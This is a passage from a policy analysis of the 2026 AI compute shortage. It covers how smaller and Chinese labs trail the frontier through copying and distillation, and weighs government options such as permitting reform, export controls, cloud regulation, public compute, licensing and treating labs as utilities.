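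Some of the best inventions also help large labs more than small ones. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, saves a larger share of compute as training runs grow. Suppose a new method doubles the effective compute of a small run but multiplies that of a large run by ten. A lab with one unit of compute then has the equivalent of two, and a lab with ten units has the equivalent of 100. The gap between them grows from tenfold to fiftyfold, even if the small lab discovered the method and published it. A small lab might also reject the method because it saved little compute in a small test. Epoch AI notes that Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed the Transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. Progress in methods therefore seems to depend heavily on compute, though we can't tell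 how heavily from a list of famous inventions.

Copying an advance takes fewer resources than inventing it, because researchers talk, change jobs and publish, and because labs have a better idea of where to look once they know something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model within months of OpenAI's first, using perhaps a tenth of the training compute (the figure for OpenAI is a guess).

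A lab that copies the leaders still has to work out which details matter and then train a model, which can take another three months. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still need to do research even when they copy. The leaders can also copy their followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights.

The third way is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a test of competition mathematics, against 97% for R1. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it scored 62% and R1 scored 72%. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 34% on GPQA, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

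Distillation needs relatively little data. About four billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At $40 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $4 million, or about three hours' rent on a gigawatt of computing capacity. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab get the same results with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. A distilled model may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere, and to become good at long tasks, it usually needs its own trial and error. A lab also can't distil a model that its owner keeps private.

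Epoch concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough in methods could change that. It admits that its evidence is thin. Of the three routes, only invention could put such a lab in the lead, and it is also the one that favours large labs.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs alone don't let newcomers catch up. A dollar buys more calculation as chips improve, and each calculation achieves more as methods improve. Training a model to classify pictures with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

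This has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone gets more from the same budget. The largest spenders use this to reach new levels of performance, so small labs keep reaching levels that the large labs have already passed.

If efficiency triples every year, a newcomer that spends a tenth as much as the leader needs about two years and one month to match the leader's present model. By then, the leader's own efficiency has also improved tenfold. The delay grows if the leader also increases its budget faster than the newcomer does, as the largest labs have tended to do.

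The delay matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and nobody would pay much for more accurate ones. A new lab can do good business in such work without reaching the frontier. Being behind matters more when firms compete directly. Pilz and colleagues give the example of trading, where the firm with the slightly better model may take most of the profit. Dylan Patel says the trading firm Jane Street has an exclusive contract for an especially fast version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

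The 2023 paper assumes that compute keeps getting cheaper, but in 2026 it became more expensive for anyone renting at short notice. Even if training methods became three times as efficient each year, B200 rents rose so much that a dollar in late November bought only a little over half as much useful training as in early March. A lab with a five-year contract at a fixed price got the full benefit of better methods. The shortage therefore weakened the access effect for newcomers, while the performance effect continued for established labs.

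### How Chinese labs stay close

China received 30% to 35% of the world's new AI compute in 2022. Dylan Patel estimates that it now receives less than 10%, while the United States gets about 70%. Apart from ByteDance, which has much more, leading Chinese labs have 0.1 to 0.2 gigawatts each, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably have at least 25 times as much. By the simple calculation above, a lab with one twenty-fifth of the leaders' compute would be about three years behind them.

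Yet they are only months behind. Raschka calculates the following delays on the day each model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

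The delay for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days by 3 December, only because no better open-weight model had come out in the previous 29 days. The delay was just 52 days if counted from when a closed model reached the same score to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released the weights 12 days later. It charged half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 for access, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

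Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is less favourable to open models than Raschka's.

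Part of the explanation is that training one model takes only part of a lab's total compute. A Chinese lab could attempt a run the size of Mythos if it gave up nearly everything else for two months, but it doesn't have the gigawatts needed for the experiments that came first. Copying and distillation replace some of those experiments, which is why they are so useful for staying close behind the leading labs, even though neither can put a lab in front.

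Giving away their weights also means Chinese labs need fewer chips for inference, and Krywko suggests that it can let far more people use a model than its developer could serve. Reflection and Thinking Machines also release their weights. But much of the revenue goes to the other companies that run the model, so the lab has less to spend on its next one.

These figures may understate the gap, since labs train for the public tests and the leaders have unreleased models. Tang Jie of Zhipu, who has an incentive to present Chinese AI as close behind, has said that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening".

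A delay of the same length can also become a bigger disadvantage. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, says they are in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If AI speeds up research, a three-month delay will mean missing more progress than it does now, and the labs with the most chips will be able to run the most AI researchers. Those labs might also keep their best models private for longer, which would leave their followers with less to distil.

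China's chip shortage may not last. Dylan Patel expects Chinese factories to supply 5 to 10 gigawatts of AI chips in 2028, and thinks China could add 50 gigawatts from all sources in 2029. If most of those chips were Chinese, they might do only as much work as 20 gigawatts of American ones, but that would still be more than any lab has today. A Chinese lab that has learned to stay three months behind the frontier with 0.2 gigawatts would then have a better chance of taking the lead than a startup that has to rent its chips from a rival.

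## What could governments do about the number of labs and the shortage?

Governments can improve a new lab's chances by helping the industry produce more compute, moving compute from one buyer to another, or changing the number of labs that compete for it. Only the first gives one lab more compute without leaving less for others.

### Permits and power

On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) says the law will speed up permits and lower costs. Opponents of a project used to have up to six years to sue over its federal environmental review, and a court that found a flaw could cancel the approval. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), they now have 150 days,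 and only people who commented during the review can sue. A court can send a flawed review back for correction, but construction no longer has to stop.

The law mostly covers power lines, pipelines and power plants. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) still calls it "very much a data center bill", because power is the biggest obstacle to opening new sites. Most environmental groups opposed it, partly because it also speeds up gas projects.

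BAAJA should increase the supply of compute, but not soon. Federal agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, and the power lines still have to be built after that. The law also helps only where power is the bottleneck. If the world has 100 chips and its data centres have room for 90, a new site allows ten more to be used, but if they already have room for 110, the new site adds nothing until factories make more chips. A faster federal review also doesn't force a town to accept a data centre that its voters have rejected.

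BAAJA also tells federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. One of the bill's sponsors estimates that data centres could contribute $55 billion to transmission lines over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The extra $3.5 billion a year is less than a third of the rent on one gigawatt of compute, so it won't slow the labs much. States could use the money to lower other customers' bills, which might reduce local opposition.

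A new data centre also needs permission to connect to the grid. In June 2026, FERC, the federal energy regulator, gave six regional grid operators 60 days to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose better ones. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders themselves didn't change any rules.

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, wanted to be able to cut power to large users that hadn't arranged matching new generation. FERC, the federal energy regulator, rejected most of this plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). In November, PJM proposed studying new data centres and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file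 closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

Data centres could connect to the grid sooner if they agreed to use less power when demand peaks. OpenAI says in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) that it is designing systems that can take training runs offline at short notice, and it asks regulators to approve such sites faster. A one-gigawatt data centre that shut down for 50 hours a year would lose about $70 million worth of computing time annually at the usual long-term rent. If the agreement let it open a year earlier, it would gain $12 billion worth.

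OpenAI also wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put urgent orders ahead of others, to get turbines and transformers for AI data centres. That would mostly redistribute scarce equipment, since a transformer that goes to a data centre can't go to a hospital or a housing development. But a guaranteed order might persuade a manufacturer to expand.

The loan guarantees it requested could do more for supply. If the government promised to repay lenders when an AI company couldn't, chip factories could expand with more confidence that their customers would be able to pay. A guarantee open to new labs could also free them from relying on Nvidia's backing. But until the new factories opened, labs with cheaper loans would bid more for the same chips. Taxpayers would also bear the losses if demand collapsed.

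### American buyers first

Export controls redistribute compute between countries. When Nvidia can't sell a chip in China, it can sell it elsewhere, or TSMC can use the wafer for another customer. The US government can enforce these controls because a few firms dominate production. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that Nvidia has 80% to 95% of the market for AI chips and that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

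The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National AI (GAIN) Act would have gone further. Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips* explains that a company seeking a licence to export advanced chips would have had to certify that it had offered them to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders. During a shortage, the second condition would have come close to banning those exports. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, intended it to stop exports to China and other adversaries while American buyers were waiting for chips, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

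The Senate attached GAIN to its annual defence bill in October 2025. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had urged senators to remove it (Mintz, *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*, 2025). In December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported that GAIN wasn't expected to be in the final bill, and Congress left it out. The Commerce Department adopted a narrower version in January 2026, when it began to consider sales of some older chips, including the H200, to China. Exporters had to certify that there were enough of these chips for American customers.

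Critics of GAIN think it would have hurt American chipmakers. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign customers would be reluctant to negotiate a purchase if an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the bill covered older chips too. These problems would be serious if chips were plentiful, but in a shortage, a chipmaker that loses a foreign customer can usually find another buyer.

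Strict controls on chip exports to China wouldn't help American labs much. By Dylan Patel's estimates, the United States gets about 70% of new AI compute and China less than 10%. Even if every chip bound for China went to an American buyer instead, American supply would grow by at most a seventh. A lab that triples its compute every year grows that much in about six weeks. Losing those chips would hurt Chinese labs far more than it would help American ones, so strict controls could reduce the number of labs near the frontier. They also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip factories, which would eventually increase the world's supply.

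### Rules for cloud and chip companies

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services, and the cloud companies gained some rights over the labs and access to sensitive information. They warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to switch suppliers and for rivals to get compute, but they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

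Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had looked at the same partnerships and decided that it couldn't treat them as mergers. In July 2025, it finished a wider inquiry into cloud computing and recommended considering special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. That November, the European Commission opened investigations into whether both companies' clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large online platforms.

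All these inquiries concern foreclosure. A regulator can block a takeover, ban an exclusive contract or forbid a cloud company from using a customer's secrets against it. These rules affect who gets existing chips but don't create new ones. They can also backfire, since a strict ban on such deals might have deprived Anthropic of its early funding and left one fewer lab at the frontier.

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets three goals for the US government: more competition among compute providers, a level playing field for companies that make AI models and applications, and open access to the platforms where those companies find customers. A compute shortage changes what several of the paper's proposals would achieve.

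| Goal | Proposal | With plentiful chips | During a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing compute providers | Make clouds compatible and ban exit fees | Customers move to cheaper clouds | Few clouds have room for them |
| A level playing field | Separate cloud companies from their AI businesses | Labs rent on more equal terms | The highest bidders get most of the chips |
| A level playing field | Fund efficient models and publish the results | Training gets cheaper | The same chips do more work |
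| Open platforms | Stop platforms from favouring their own AI | New labs reach more customers | They do so only if they have chips to serve them |

Separating clouds from labs could even reduce the number of frontier labs. Corrigan argues that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have an unfair advantage because they get compute at cost while other developers pay a premium. But an independent Google Cloud would have no reason to save chips for Gemini, so Google's lab would have to outbid OpenAI and Anthropic for them. If it couldn't, there might be two leading labs instead of three.

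Another proposal is to regulate cloud companies like utilities and stop them from favouring particular customers. Microsoft could no longer serve its own products first and leave its cloud customers with what remains. The regulator would still need a way to ration chips. Suppose a cloud has 100 chips and labs A and B each ask for 60. If the cloud fills the same share of every order, each lab gets 50. But if A asks for 120, it gets 67 and B gets 33, so both labs have a reason to exaggerate. An auction would avoid that but favour the richest labs.

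### Public compute

Governments can also provide compute themselves. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers access to computers, many of which belong to private companies. The European Union has been setting up "AI factories", which open public supercomputers to researchers and small firms. In 2025 it also proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If all five were built with chips that use as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell, they would have 1.25 gigawatts in total, less than either OpenAI or Anthropic had at the start of 2026.

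Compute on this scale could support university research and smaller companies, but dividing it among many users wouldn't produce a frontier lab. A government could put all of it into one lab, but would then have to pick the lab.

Buying compute in a tight market also raises its price for everyone else. Suppose a government rents five of the 40 chips in the earlier market for university researchers. The other customers get the output of the remaining 35, the price rises from $60 to $65, and customer surplus falls from $800 to $612.50. The research may well be worth more than that loss. But small companies that don't qualify for public compute would be worse off, and chip owners would collect higher rents, partly from taxpayers.

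The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, expected the original NAIRR plan to amount to one or a few contracts with the big cloud companies. It warned that providing compute wouldn't by itself change a concentrated market.

Corrigan describes a more ambitious proposal, a cloud owned and run by the government that would compete with private clouds as the US Postal Service competes with FedEx. It could force private clouds to cut prices when they have spare machines, but when they have rented everything out, it could do so only by adding new chips. A government that wants to avoid driving up rental prices should therefore pay for additional chip factory capacity years ahead instead of competing for existing machines.

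### Would CSET's plan speed up the race?

Corrigan argues that competition benefits innovation and national security. If a few American companies build similar models, they may share weaknesses and miss ideas that a foreign rival finds, as many thought DeepSeek had done. Corrigan also cites research suggesting that competition encourages innovation up to a point, after which low profits leave companies with less to invest.

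Most of CSET's proposals would mainly help companies that aren't near the frontier, which weakens the objection that more labs and cheaper compute would make the race more dangerous. In the race models, an extra team mostly adds danger when it is close enough to threaten the leader. A startup that builds software for hospitals, for example, needs a fair place in an app store, and its success gives OpenAI little reason to rush its next model.

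Publishing more efficient methods is harder to reconcile with caution. It would ease the shortage for everyone, including careless labs and foreign rivals, and would shrink the leader's advantage, leaving it less room to slow down. Governments could reduce this risk by paying for efficiency research on small, specialised models, though some of the resulting methods would probably work on large models too.

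### Merging the labs

A government could also accept that there will be few labs and try to control them. The most drastic way is to merge them into a national project. This can stop labs from using scarce chips to repeat each other's work, though it adds no chips. In the earlier example where each lab trains on five of the 40 chips, merging two labs frees five chips for customers and lowers the price from $70 to $65.

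A merged project would probably use at least some of those chips for a larger training run, especially if the government had created it to beat China. Customers would then gain less, and they couldn't switch to a competitor if the project served them badly. A merger would also concentrate power, which made Forethought doubtful about it.

### Licences

Under a licensing system, a lab could train or release a powerful model only after meeting certain conditions. The United States came close to this in June 2026, when the government controlled the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A proper licensing law could at least set out in advance what labs had to prove.

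A government could also limit the number of labs by issuing licences. In the earlier market with plentiful chips, three labs were best for society but free entry led to seven, so a government that knew the right number could issue three licences. The three labs would then lobby to keep the others out. A fourth lab would cost each of them $144 in profit, or $432 in total, while the newcomer would gain only $156, so the existing labs could afford to spend far more on lobbying than the newcomer could.

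Even a licence open to everyone can favour established labs, because some compliance costs don't depend on a lab's size. Suppose security, testing and legal work cost every lab $100 million a year. That would be about an eighth of 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at October's rate. Reflection has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.8 billion a year for compute, and the extra $100 million would add more than 5% to that.

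Exempting small companies solves this problem but can leave dangerous models exempt too. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to publish a safety framework only if their annual revenue is above $500 million. SSI, which had no revenue in July 2026, could train a dangerous model without having to publish a framework. A threshold based on the compute used for training would cover such a lab, and the government could protect new labs without lowering the standard by helping them pay for tests.

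Governments could also enforce licences through the chip supply. The AI Now Institute mentions a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to sell AI chips only to companies that can show they use them safely and ethically. Nvidia would lose less money by following this rule during a shortage, because it could sell the chips to another customer. But a lab that was refused chips could still rent them from a cloud company, so the rule would have to cover rentals too.

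### Labs as utilities

Governments often let one company supply water or electricity, then regulate its prices and require it to serve everyone. In principle, they could do the same with AI. In the market with plentiful chips, an unregulated monopolist charges $60, and the total surplus after training costs is $2,300. A regulator could instead set a price of about $21, just enough to cover training and running costs. The surplus would rise to about $3,100, more than the $2,700 that three competing labs produce.

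The regulator would need to know the lab's true costs, which is difficult when methods change every few months. It would also have to leave the lab a reason to improve. A lab allowed to charge only enough to cover its costs gains little from reducing them, and a lab with no rivals may not bother to build a better model.

Price controls work especially badly in a shortage. With 40 chips and a controlled price of $21, customers would ask for about 79 units of AI work and get 40. Some people who badly needed AI would go without, while others used it for trivial tasks because it was cheap. The regulator would have to decide which customers to serve first, or let the price rise and tax the scarcity rent.

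Corrigan cites AT&T as a historical example of a protected company. Its telephone monopoly helped pay for Bell Labs, whose work led to semiconductors and solar cells. But AT&T kept the answering machine and the speakerphone off the market for fear of harming its business. A 1956 antitrust settlement made it license more than 7,800 patents for free, and economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%.

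A similar rule could make a dominant AI lab share its efficient methods. That would ease the shortage without waiting for new factories and data centres. But it could also spread dangerous capabilities, so a regulator would need to separate methods that save compute from those that mainly make models more powerful, though these are often the same methods.

### More compute, less time

Measures that increase the supply of compute ease the contest between labs, but they may also leave less time to make AI safe. Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a lab has 27 times as much compute as today. If the lab's compute triples every year, it reaches that level in three years. If shortages mean its compute only doubles every year, it takes about four years and nine months, which gives safety researchers another 21 months.

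Better methods shrink that benefit. If each year they also triple what a chip can do, the lab needs 18 months with plentiful supply and 22 months with the shortage. The shortage then delays the lab by only four months. It also makes those months less useful, because safety work has to compete for chips.

Deliberately prolonging the shortage is a poor safety policy because it slows hospitals and schools as well as frontier training, and it has the least effect on the labs that can pay the most. A government that wants more time could instead limit the largest training runs directly and let the supply of compute grow for other uses. It would need to inspect data centres, since the same chips can be used for frontier training and for other work, and it would need other countries to accept similar limits.

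A government could attach safety conditions to the help it gives data centres. OpenAI has asked for faster grid connections for data centres that can cut their power use. Regulators could also offer faster connections to sites whose tenants let outside experts test their models and check their monitoring. Careful labs would then get new compute sooner than careless ones. To keep the offer from favouring the largest labs, the government would have to pay for enough independent testers that new labs didn't have to wait behind Anthropic and OpenAI.
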